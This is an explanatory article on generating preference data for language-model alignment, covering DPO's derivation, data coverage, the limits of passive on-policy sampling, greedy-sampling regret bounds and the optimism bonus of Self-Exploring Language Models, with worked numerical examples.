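# Self-exploring and synthetic-negative methods for generating preference data in language model alignment

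## Preference pairs, how models learn from them, and what coverage means

Large language models first learn to continue text and then, usually, to imitate good answers to instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Neither step provides much information about which of two fluent answers people would prefer. Alignment training adds this information, often through preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

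Each such record is a preference pair, in which the better answer is called the chosen answer and the worse one the rejected answer. For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", the chosen answer might explain that air scatters short wavelengths of sunlight more than long ones, and the rejected answer might claim that the sky reflects the sea. The pair records only which answer is better, so what a model can learn from it depends heavily on which two answers it contains. Researchers have tried to improve these pairs either by pushing the model towards unfamiliar answers or by producing bad answers on purpose.

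### How a model learns from a pair

The mathematics starts with a model of the judge, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number for how good it is, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

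The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a gap of one gives 73 per cent and a gap of two gives 88 per cent. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) adopt this model in *The Importance of Online Data* and point out its main restriction, which is that it cannot represent judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Training then looks for a policy π, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, that earns high reward without drifting far from where it began. The usual objective is to maximise

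(average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce answers for which the reward estimate is useless, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

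The older way to pursue this objective, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two steps: fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the policy against it by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The objective has an exact solution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

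where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible answer, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), is the implicit reward: the policy's own probabilities do the work of a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average over all pairs of

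L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

in which y_w is the chosen answer (the winner), y_l the rejected one (the loser), and the logarithms are natural.

In this example, β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +1 for the chosen answer and −2 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen answer, and about one-seventh as likely to produce the rejected one. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.1 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.3. The predicted preference is σ(0.3), about 0.57, and the loss is −log 0.57, about 0.55. Before training, the two models were identical, so both log-ratios were zero, the predicted preference was 0.5 and the loss was about 0.69.

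Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order, which is 0.43 in the example. The weight is largest for pairs that the policy orders wrongly and small for pairs that it already orders correctly and confidently.

The loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same 0.3 and the same loss as +1 and −2. In the first case, though, both answers have become less likely. Song, Swamy and colleagues discuss several reports of this behaviour in real training. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, possibly ones that no judge has ever seen.

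### Where pairs come from

In the standard human procedure, a fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt and a paid labeller picks the better one. These labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, reports that raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what any model can learn from their labels.

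Much open research instead trains offline, on a fixed dataset collected before training begins. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a widely used example, *UltraFeedback*. They gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and, for each one, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. They also added a randomly drawn principle to each model's prompt to vary its behaviour. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, seeing all four answers to an instruction at once and writing a rationale for each score. This produced 340,025 pairs, compared with 118,263 in Anthropic's helpfulness set, the largest human-labelled set in their comparison.

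A model that trains on UltraFeedback learns mostly from off-policy answers, meaning answers that other models produced. Answers sampled from the model being trained are on-policy, but after enough updates they become effectively off-policy because the model has changed.

Iterative online labelling deals with this by collecting pairs during training. In the protocol from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), the current policy generates two answers to a prompt, and a person or a stronger model labels them. The new pair joins the dataset, and DPO on everything collected so far produces the next policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant that labels a large batch in each round and trains on that batch alone. In both versions, each round of training has to wait for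 new labels, which is a strong practical reason to use a model as the judge.

AI judging of this kind draws heavily on *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's procedure for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. It replaces those labels with a constitution, a short written list of principles.

Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. After each answer, the researchers instructed the model to criticise it using one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and then to rewrite it in light of the criticism. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, but its revised answer called the break-in an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers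 ran four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

The fine-tuned model then generated two answers to each harmful prompt to form a preference pair. A feedback model received both answers as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle such as picking the answer that a wise, ethical and polite person would more likely give. Its probabilities for options A and B served as the label, so a label could be 0.7 and not just 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues combined the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on them and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

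The procedure predates DPO but can be used with it. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, reran both stages on Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model, using GPT-4o as the judge and replacing reinforcement learning with DPO on about 5,000 pairs. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 per cent, while the average score on a conversation benchmark fell by 9.8 per cent. The baseline had gone through neither stage, so neither change can be attributed to the preference pairs alone. The final model also tended to repeat its closing pleasantries over and over, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revisions.

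In the comparison stage of Constitutional AI, both answers are ordinary attempts by the same model, and their ranking is unknown until the judge compares them. The critique stage produces a pair whose order is already known, a harmful draft and its improved revision, but Bai and colleagues used only the revisions.

### Coverage

Each of these sources amounts to a distribution over answers. Write μ(y | x) for the probability that answer y turns up when someone collects data for prompt x. Coverage describes how far that distribution includes the answers that the best policy π* would give. The measure is the largest ratio between the two, over all prompts and answers:

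C = max π*(y | x) / μ(y | x)

A small C means good coverage, and C = 1 means that the two distributions are the same. If the best policy gives an answer with probability 0.6 and the data source produces it with probability 0.001, the ratio is 600. A thousand answers drawn from the source for that prompt would include this one once on average, but real datasets contain only a handful of answers per prompt.

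An answer only modestly better than the others can produce ratios this large. Suppose the reference model supplies the data, β = 0.1, and, for simplicity, all the other answers to the prompt are equally good. The formula for π* then raises an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.6 if its reward exceeds the others' by about 0.73. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would prefer that answer to any one of the others only about two times in three. The exponential in the formula turns this modest preference into a large shift in probability, and a smaller β makes the shift larger.

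Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if an answer has no chance of appearing in the data, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged, however well the model fits the pairs it has. This result is idealised because a neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of answers missing from the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues show that this extrapolation can lead DPO to the best answer when the data contain only inferior ones, provided the model's structure links them in the right way. It can also raise the probability of poor answers. The safe conclusion is that DPO gets no direct signal about a missing answer and may generalise to it well or badly.

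Theorists use several versions of the measure. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) averages the ratio under the best policy instead of taking its maximum. If the best policy in the example gives its remaining 0.4 to an answer that also has probability 0.4 in the data, the average is 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 1, or about 360, so a single answer that is rare in the data still accounts for nearly all of the average.

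The choice of which policies the data must cover matters more. The definition above requires coverage of only the best policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) distinguishes algorithms for which this is enough from those that need data covering every candidate policy and otherwise exploit errors in the learned reward. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that offline DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the ratio is bounded for all policies. For RLHF with fresh samples from the policy, a bound for policies close to the reference model is enough. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that any dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to give enough coverage for the strongest models.

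With online labelling, μ changes as the policy does. Kim and colleagues show, for a simplified class of policies and a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that each round of on-policy DPO can move the policy to a region with better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. To reach an error of ε, the online learner needs a number of labels proportional to C · log(1/ε), while an offline learner needs a number proportional to C/ε² in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, these are about 5C and 10,000C. The result requires batches large enough for the initial coverage. A loop that relies only on chance to sample a good answer may never draw one.

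### Pair quality

A preference dataset can contain excellent answers and still be poor training data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares preference datasets by scale, label noise and information content, three properties distinct from coverage. The quality of a single pair depends on whether the label is correct, whether the answers differ in a useful way, and how close they are to what the model itself generates.

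Wrong labels are a particular worry with AI judges. Song's survey lists known biases towards longer answers, whichever answer comes first, and text from the judge's own model family. This own-family bias could affect UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored its own answers as well as those of other models.

A difference between two answers is useful if it relates to what the developer wants the model to learn. Two near-identical answers provide almost no signal, and a pair in which one answer loses only because it is shorter mostly teaches the model to write longer answers. A wide gap in quality doesn't guarantee a useful pair either. When Pan and colleagues held the chosen answers fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance barely changed, whereas better chosen answers helped consistently. This finding casts doubt on efforts to improve a dataset by changing its rejected answers.

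Training answers are more useful when they are close to what the model already produces, because correcting a mistake it never makes is largely wasted effort. According to Song's survey, some offline methods therefore give less weight to answers the current policy is unlikely to produce. But closeness also tends to reduce coverage, since the answers most like the model's usual output are the least likely to include something new.

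One way to get more informative pairs is to find new answers and have them labelled. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the training objective so that the model generates potentially good answers from regions the data barely cover. An AI judge then ranks them. This method aims directly at coverage, and its success depends on whether the judge can assess unfamiliar text. The other way is to write the worse answer deliberately, for example by having a model break a stated principle, so that the developer knows the label in advance and needs no judge. This gives control over the difference between the two answers, but it widens the range of good answers only if the chosen answer is also new.

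## Why sampling from the model alone can miss good answers

Online DPO repeatedly samples two answers, labels them and retrains the model. It starts from the reference model, so the first pairs mostly contain answers that the reference model is likely to give. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because nothing in the loop favours new answers, which come only from the randomness of sampling.

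Suppose the reference model gives one excellent answer with probability 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 rounds of two samples each, this answer has about an 18 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Until it appears, no preference label can cover it. Meanwhile, DPO makes the better common answers more likely relative to the worse ones, so the next round samples the same common answers but draws the better ones more often. The policy's average score can therefore rise for a long time without the excellent answer being sampled.

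The reference model still affects which answers are sampled in later rounds, because DPO reweights its probabilities by estimated reward. An answer that is rare under the reference model becomes common only if its estimated reward is high. Before the judge has scored it, a high estimate can come only from generalisation from similar answers.

### A two-answer example

Xie and colleagues prove that sampling from the model alone can fail badly, using a problem with one prompt and two answers, a and b, whose rewards are 1 and ½. The reference model gives answer a with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between only two policies, the reference model and the best policy. At β = 0.05, the reference model gives answer a about 8 per cent of the time, and the best policy gives it more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

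Online DPO starts from the reference model, so both samples will usually be b. A pair that compares b with itself has zero margin in the DPO loss, so the loss is the same for either policy. The learner may therefore keep the reference model. The proof assumes that it does, so the next round starts from the same model.

A round produces two copies of b with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. The chance that this happens in every one of T rounds is therefore at least (1 − 2ε)^T, or roughly 37 per cent when T = 1/(2ε). Substituting for ε gives the number of rounds in the theorem:

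T = ½ · exp(1/(8β))

Up to that point, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value of the training objective. The 1/8 bound is conservative, since the formula in the proof gives a shortfall of about 0.33 at β = 0.05. The number of rounds is about 6 at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards. With rewards of 1 and ½, the theorem covers only β below about 0.087, which excludes the 0.1 that Xie and colleagues use in their experiments. But multiplying the rewards and β by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged. If the rewards are 4 and 2, so that a judge prefers the better answer 88 per cent of the time instead of 62, the same argument gives about 74 rounds at β = 0.1 and about 11,000 at β = 0.05.

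The exponential growth also comes from a choice in the construction, which makes the better answer, a, rarer as β falls. If the reference model gave answer a with probability 0.08 at every β, lowering β would not make it harder to find. The difficulty depends on coverage, measured by the ratio C. The best policy almost always gives answer a, so C is about 1/ε, and online DPO can be stuck for about C/2 rounds. A small β matters because it allows the best policy to rely on answers that are extremely rare under the reference model.

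Real training differs from the example in ways that mostly help. Two sampled answers are rarely identical, so most pairs carry some information, and a language model can apply what it learns from one prompt or answer to others. The example shows that passive exploration is not guaranteed to find a good answer quickly, but it does not show how often passive exploration fails to do so in practice.

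Training fails in this example even though every answer comes from the current policy. Sampling from the current policy is therefore not enough to fix the weakness of offline DPO, although researchers often recommend it because they blame that weakness on the use of answers from other models. Xie and colleagues add that the same failure occurs with offline DPO and with versions that collect large batches, where the number of pairs counts instead of the number of rounds. Their algorithm, XPO, adds an optimism bonus to DPO to avoid this dependence on the reference model, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* uses a similar bonus.

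### How on-policy sampling can improve coverage

The argument for plain sampling depends on a proof by Kim and colleagues that coverage starts to improve once the data contain some information about the best policy.

Their theorem applies to a simplified language model in which a list of d numbers, called features, describes each answer. A policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by the exponential of a weighted sum of its features, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. Learning the policy means learning the weights, so a label on one answer also affects every answer with similar features. The analysis assumes that some setting of the weights gives the best policy exactly, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the best policy gives answers that vary in every feature direction.

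Coverage here compares how much the features vary under two policies. It is poor if the best policy's answers differ in some respect in which the sampled answers are nearly all alike. Write r for the distance between the current weights and the best ones, and C(r) for the worst coverage of any policy within that distance. C(r) is never more than e^(2r), and it equals 1 when r is zero. One round of DPO on n fresh pairs then gives, with high probability,

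(new distance)² ≤ A · C(r) / n

where A collects the constants and logarithms. A smaller distance gives better coverage, and better coverage gives a smaller distance after the next round.

For example, if C(r) has the crude value e^(2r), the starting distance is 3 and the batch size makes A/n equal to 0.01, the bound on the distance falls to about 2.0, 0.75, 0.21 and 0.12 over four rounds. With a batch one-third as large, the bound rises to about 3.5 after the first round, so the argument cannot show any improvement. The theorem therefore requires every batch to exceed a threshold that depends on the initial model's coverage.

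Above the threshold, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. If the initial distance is at most R, reaching a distance of ε takes a number of labels proportional to the larger of C(R) · log(R/ε) and R²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Both on-policy sampling and offline learning have the usual 1/ε² dependence on precision, but in offline learning that term is also multiplied by the initial coverage. In a refinement of the theorem, Kim and colleagues conclude that batches should be large at the start, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

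They also propose a way to remove the dependence on initial coverage. Half the answers come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that they design in advance to spread over all the feature directions. With this mix, two rounds are enough. This deliberate exploration requires a known list of features and a separate calculation for every prompt. Their experiments on summarisation and chat use ordinary on-policy sampling instead.

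The summarisation experiment used Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. The on-policy version generated and labelled two new summaries per prompt in each of five rounds, while the offline version made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Over five repeated runs, the on-policy models gained significantly more, and the offline models stalled or got worse after the first pass. However, the on-policy version had received five times as many labelled pairs by the end, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of fresh samples from that of more labels.

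The general-chat experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used UltraFeedback for training, with β = 0.05. Each model's score was its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge. The original model scored 32.0 per cent, offline DPO reached 41.3 after three passes, and on-policy DPO scored 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 after its first, second and third rounds. These gains support using fresh samples in practice, but they are not direct evidence about coverage, since a win rate can rise when a model more consistently gives good answers it could already produce.

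### Guarantees for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for doing without a bonus in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their algorithm fits a reward function to the labels collected so far, computes the best policy for that estimate and samples the first answer in each pair from it. The second answer comes from the reference model. "Greedy" means that the algorithm uses the estimated reward without adjusting for uncertainty. The policy is still random, so it doesn't always choose the most probable word.

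The proof relies on a limit that the KL penalty places on the best policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does the constant that rescales the probabilities. The best policy for any such reward function therefore satisfies

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(1/β)

If the best policy gives an answer often, the reference model must also give it with some minimum probability, which depends on β. For an answer with probability 0.5 under the best policy, that minimum is about 0.18 at β = 1, so ordinary sampling will find the answer quickly. At β = 0.1, the minimum falls to about 1 in 44,000.

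Wu and colleagues measure success by regret, which adds up, over all rounds, the gap between the objective value of the best policy and that of the current one. They assume that the true reward function belongs to a finite list of N candidates. For Bradley-Terry labels, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after T rounds is at most

(4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d_E · log(N·T/δ)

Here d_E is the eluder dimension, which measures how often candidate reward functions can agree on all the earlier answers yet disagree about the next one. If d_E does not grow quickly, the regret grows with log T, so the average gap per round shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. Without a KL penalty, the standard worst-case regret for bandit problems grows with √T.

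They prove a similar result for judges who do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, including those with circular preferences, though the constant in that proof grows roughly as exp(9/β). In the offline case, the number of pairs needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε, multiplied by the coverage of the data and another exponential in 1/β. This is compatible with the 1/ε² that Kim and colleagues prove for offline learners, because the two papers measure different errors. Kim and colleagues measure the distance between weights, while the 1/ε result measures the gap in the objective, which grows with the square of that distance.

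Wu and colleagues run very small simulations, each with six possible answers, five-dimensional features and randomly drawn prompts, and average the results over five runs. They compare greedy sampling with two strengths of optimism for each kind of judge. At β = 1, all the methods converge at similar rates, though greedy sampling accumulates slightly more regret. Greedy sampling also converges at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3. Even at β = 1/3, the best policy can make an answer at most about 20 times as likely as the reference model does, so none of these runs includes a good answer that is hard to find. The results are consistent with the theorem, but the simulations don't test passive exploration where it is most likely to fail.

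*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes the eluder dimension from the guarantee. The probabilities that any two candidate policies give an answer differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β), so the data from every earlier round cover the current policy up to that factor. The expected squared error of the reward estimate in round t is then about exp(2/β)/t, and the sum of these errors over T rounds grows as log T. When the learner sees a numerical score for each answer, the regret is of order (1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(N·T/δ). The paper also extends the approach to preference labels.

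### Whether the results conflict

The theorem of Xie and colleagues and the greedy result can seem to contradict each other, but they may differ because the two algorithms choose their pairs differently. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) divides online methods into symmetric ones, which draw both answers from one policy, and non-symmetric ones, and cites the two-answer example as a weakness of symmetric methods. The greedy algorithm is non-symmetric because its second answer comes from the reference model.

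That difference doesn't help in the two-answer example. The greedy policy also starts as the reference model, so both answers in the first pair come from the same distribution and are usually b. If ties again leave the reference model in place, the algorithm gets stuck for just as long. The example also satisfies the assumptions of the greedy theorem, because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are only two candidate reward functions.

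The theorems are compatible because the greedy bound is large enough to allow for this failure. A shortfall of at least 1/8 in each of ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds adds up to a regret of at least exp(1/(8β))/16. This lower bound also grows exponentially in 1/β, but much more slowly than the upper bound. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factor is necessary. The example suggests that better proofs could reduce it, but greedy sampling cannot avoid an exponential factor.

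Kim and colleagues' result is consistent with both. They accept that the first batch must be large enough to overcome poor initial coverage, and cite the two-answer example to explain why this is unavoidable when sampling from the reference model. Their analysis describes how quickly learning proceeds after that batch. They also take R to be about 1/β, which amounts to assuming bounded rewards. In the worst case C(R) grows exponentially in R, so a small β can make the required batch very large in their theorem too.

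The table compares the exponential quantities for rewards between 0 and 1.

| β | Rounds without progress in the two-answer example | Largest ratio between the best policy and the reference model | Exponential factor in the greedy bound, exp(2/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theorem does not apply | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | theorem does not apply | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 0.05 | 6 | 490 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
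| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

At β = 1, the greedy guarantee is informative and plain sampling is a sound choice. At β = 0.1, the guarantee has almost no practical use. Regret can't grow by more than about one per round, so a bound in the hundreds of millions doesn't meaningfully limit regret over a run of ordinary length. The two-answer example, by contrast, shows a serious delay at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.05 six wasted rounds would hardly matter unless the rewards were more widely spread.

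Wang and colleagues find the same pattern when they compare greedy sampling with algorithms that add a bonus for uncertainty. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the KL penalty is strong, but loses this advantage to the bonus algorithms as the penalty weakens. Both guarantees are upper bounds on regret, so the algorithms may rank differently on a particular problem.

According to Kim and colleagues, standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1. For most of that range, the greedy guarantee is too loose to be reassuring, and the two-answer example shows only that failure is possible. The coverage-improvement theorem is more useful there if the reference model gives good answers often enough for a realistically sized batch to include some. That condition is plausible for tone, formatting or clarity, where a fine-tuned model often produces both good and bad versions. It is much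 less plausible for a proof or program that the model almost never gets right, where more rounds of plain sampling may only improve the choice among wrong answers.

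## Self-Exploring Language Models: adding optimism to DPO

Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM) goes beyond plain sampling by adding one term to the DPO loss, an optimism bonus meant to favour answers whose quality is still uncertain. Zhang and colleagues released the method in May 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

### From an optimistic reward function to one loss

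The derivation starts with a separate reward function, as in RLHF. Many reward functions usually fit the same preference labels. Suppose the labels show only that answer A beats answer B. Two reward functions might both give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, but one might give 0 and the other 3 to an answer C that no judge has seen. Both fit the labels equally well, so ordinary fitting gives no basis for choosing between them.

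SELM favors the second function because its best answer scores higher. A policy trained on that function will produce C often, so the judge will soon label it. If C is good, the learner has found a better answer. Otherwise, the new labels are evidence against the function that overrated it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

In its simplest form, the learner chooses the reward function r that minimises

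(loss on the preference labels) − α · max r(x, y)

where the maximum is over all answers y. The optimism coefficient α sets how much accuracy on the labels the learner will give up for a higher best reward. At α = 0.01, raising C's reward by 3 is worth up to 0.03 of extra loss. The problem has two levels, since the learner has to find the best answer under each reward function before it can compare the functions.

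Taken literally, this objective has a flaw. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of the predicted preferences, but it lowers the objective by 10α, so the learner could improve its score forever without learning anything. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average reward of the reference model's answers, which cancels any such shift. The bonus then measures how far the best answers exceed the reference model's usual ones. They also replace the single best answer with the best policy under the usual KL penalty. For one prompt, the inner problem becomes

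F(r) = max over π of [ (average of r under π) − (average of r under π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

and the outer problem is to minimise the label loss minus α · F(r).

The average under π_ref does not depend on π, so the best policy for a given r is the one from the DPO derivation. Substituting it gives

F(r) = β log Z(x) − (average of r under π_ref)

The last step repeats DPO's change of variables and writes the reward as β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The constant Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref. With this reward, it becomes the sum of the policy's own probabilities, which is 1, so β log Z(x) is zero. Only the average under π_ref remains, and the part of it that contains log π_ref does not change during training. The final loss is

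L_SELM = L_DPO + α · β · (average of log π(y | x) over answers drawn from π_ref)

Training minimises the whole expression, so the added term lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's answers. Apart from a constant, this is the same as subtracting αβ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) from the DPO loss. This divergence averages over the reference model's answers, whereas the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the trained model's answers. SELM therefore encourages the first kind of divergence, although its derivation penalises the second.

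### What the term does to three answers

A small calculation shows the effect, treating the policy as a simple softmax with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and ordinary DPO updates have already moved the policy some way from the reference model.

| Answer | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the current policy | Push on the logit, as a multiple of αβ |
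|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |

For this kind of policy, the push on each logit is αβ times the difference between the current and reference probabilities. A single very large step that changes the logits by −0.10, 0 and +0.10 would move the probabilities to about 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17.

Answer C gains because the policy has already made it more likely, and its rarity under the reference model has no direct effect. If DPO had instead lowered C from 0.05 to 0.01 and raised A to 0.74, the term would push C down further, because it amplifies changes that the DPO loss has begun. When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every push is zero. This also holds for a neural network, although the estimate from a batch of sampled answers will be noisy.

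Zhang and colleagues describe the same effect through the implicit reward. Their version of the gradient lowers the log-probability of each answer drawn from the current policy with a weight of π_ref/π, which is large when the implicit reward is low. The weights in the example are 1.17 for A, 1 for B and 0.33 for C. Since probabilities sum to one, lowering A's probability the most leaves more for C.

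The term is therefore only as reliable as the implicit reward. C may have gained probability because it resembles answers the judge preferred, or because DPO made both answers in some pair less likely and the lost probability happened to go to C. The term reinforces the gain in either case.

According to one of the paper's theorems, the added term makes answers with low implicit reward less likely. In the proof, the policy that minimises implicit reward while staying close to the current policy is the reference model. Multiplying the current probabilities in the example by the three weights gives the reference model's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The theorem follows from the definition of implicit reward and holds whether the policy is trained well or badly, so it does not show that the answers losing probability are bad.

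Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to argue that SELM corrects a weakness of DPO. Any change from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's answers, and they say DPO therefore favours unseen answers indiscriminately. But SELM lowers the same average even further. Any improvement must therefore come from which answers gain probability, and that again depends on whether the implicit reward is accurate for answers outside the data.

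With the simple softmax, if an answer appears in no preference pair, the DPO loss does not stop its probability from falling towards zero. The logarithm of that probability can fall without limit, so the combined loss has no minimum. In practice, a small α, a short training run and the parameters that different answers share in a neural network limit the damage.

Even so, the term can solve the two-answer problem of Xie and colleagues, because it breaks the tie in the DPO loss between the reference model and the best policy. At β = 0.05, KL(π_ref ‖ π) is about 6.7 for the best policy and zero for the reference model, so any positive α gives the best policy the lower total loss after the first round.

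This escape relies on the learner choosing between two complete policies. A softmax policy trained by gradient descent from the reference model would not move, because the DPO loss and the added term would both have zero gradient there. In real training, DPO normally moves the policy away from the reference model first, and the added term then amplifies that change.

### How the algorithm changes the dataset

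SELM begins with an existing preference dataset and divides it into equal parts, one for each round of training. A round has four steps:

1. Take the next part of the dataset, in which each prompt already has a chosen and a rejected answer.
2. Sample one new answer to each prompt from the current reference model.
3. Have a judge rank the three answers, then keep the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one.
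4. Train the policy on these pairs with the SELM loss, then use the trained policy as the reference model in the next round.

Each prompt appears in only one part, so it receives at most one new answer from these rounds. If the new answer were equally likely to take any of the three ranks, the judge would make it the chosen answer for a third of the prompts, make it the rejected answer for another third, and discard it for the rest.

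A new chosen answer can improve coverage, while a new rejected answer shows the model one of its own mistakes. Dropping the middle answer usually widens the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The judge also reranks the two old answers, so it can reverse their original order.

The optimism term affects the data one round late. In the first round, the new answers come from a model that has not yet trained with the term. In the second and third rounds, they come from the policy trained in the previous round. Training stops after the third round, so no later labels can correct the last update, which still favours uncertain answers.

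Zhang and colleagues expect the DPO loss to outweigh the optimism term as labels accumulate. That argument applies to an algorithm that trains on all the data collected so far. But in the version they ran, each round uses only its own part of the data and α is fixed, so the balance does not automatically shift towards the DPO loss.

### The regret theorem

The paper also proves a guarantee for a theoretical version of SELM. With high probability, its regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

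√( d · exp(2R_max) · T · log(N/δ) )

Here N is the number of candidate policies, δ is the allowed probability of failure and R_max bounds the size of the rewards. The quantity d measures how well small errors on past answers ensure small errors on the next ones. For policies that depend on a fixed list of features, as in the analysis by Kim and colleagues, d is roughly proportional to the number of features.

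Since regret grows with √T, the average gap per round shrinks as 1/√T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is slower than the 1/T rate of Wu and colleagues' greedy method, but the SELM bound has no exponential factor in 1/β. Its exponential factor is exp(2R_max), which is 7.4 at R_max = 1 for any β.

The bound still grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The number of rounds needed to reach a given average gap is proportional to exp(2R_max), which is about 22,000 at R_max = 5. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* describes this as a weakness of all earlier online methods. The problem is most serious when one answer nearly always beats another, as with questions that have an objectively correct answer.

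The theoretical version of the algorithm differs from the one used in the experiments in ways that matter to the proof. It starts with no data and keeps the same reference model throughout. Each round, it draws one prompt, pairs an answer from the current policy with one from the reference model, adds the pair to all the earlier ones and finds the exact optimum of the objective. The practical algorithm reuses answers from other models, drops the middle of three answers, trains briefly on one part of the data at a time and keeps replacing the reference model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the versions differ and that their proof technique comes from Xie and colleagues. The theorem supports optimism as a principle but does not guarantee anything about the trained models.

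### Results against iterative DPO

The experiments used a version of UltraFeedback with about 61,000 preference pairs, split into three parts of about 20,000. The judge was PairRM, a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues applied three rounds of SELM directly to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned with human feedback. They also used Zephyr-7B-SFT, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, and gave it one round of ordinary DPO on the first part of the data before starting SELM. They avoided the finished version of Zephyr because it had already been trained on UltraFeedback.

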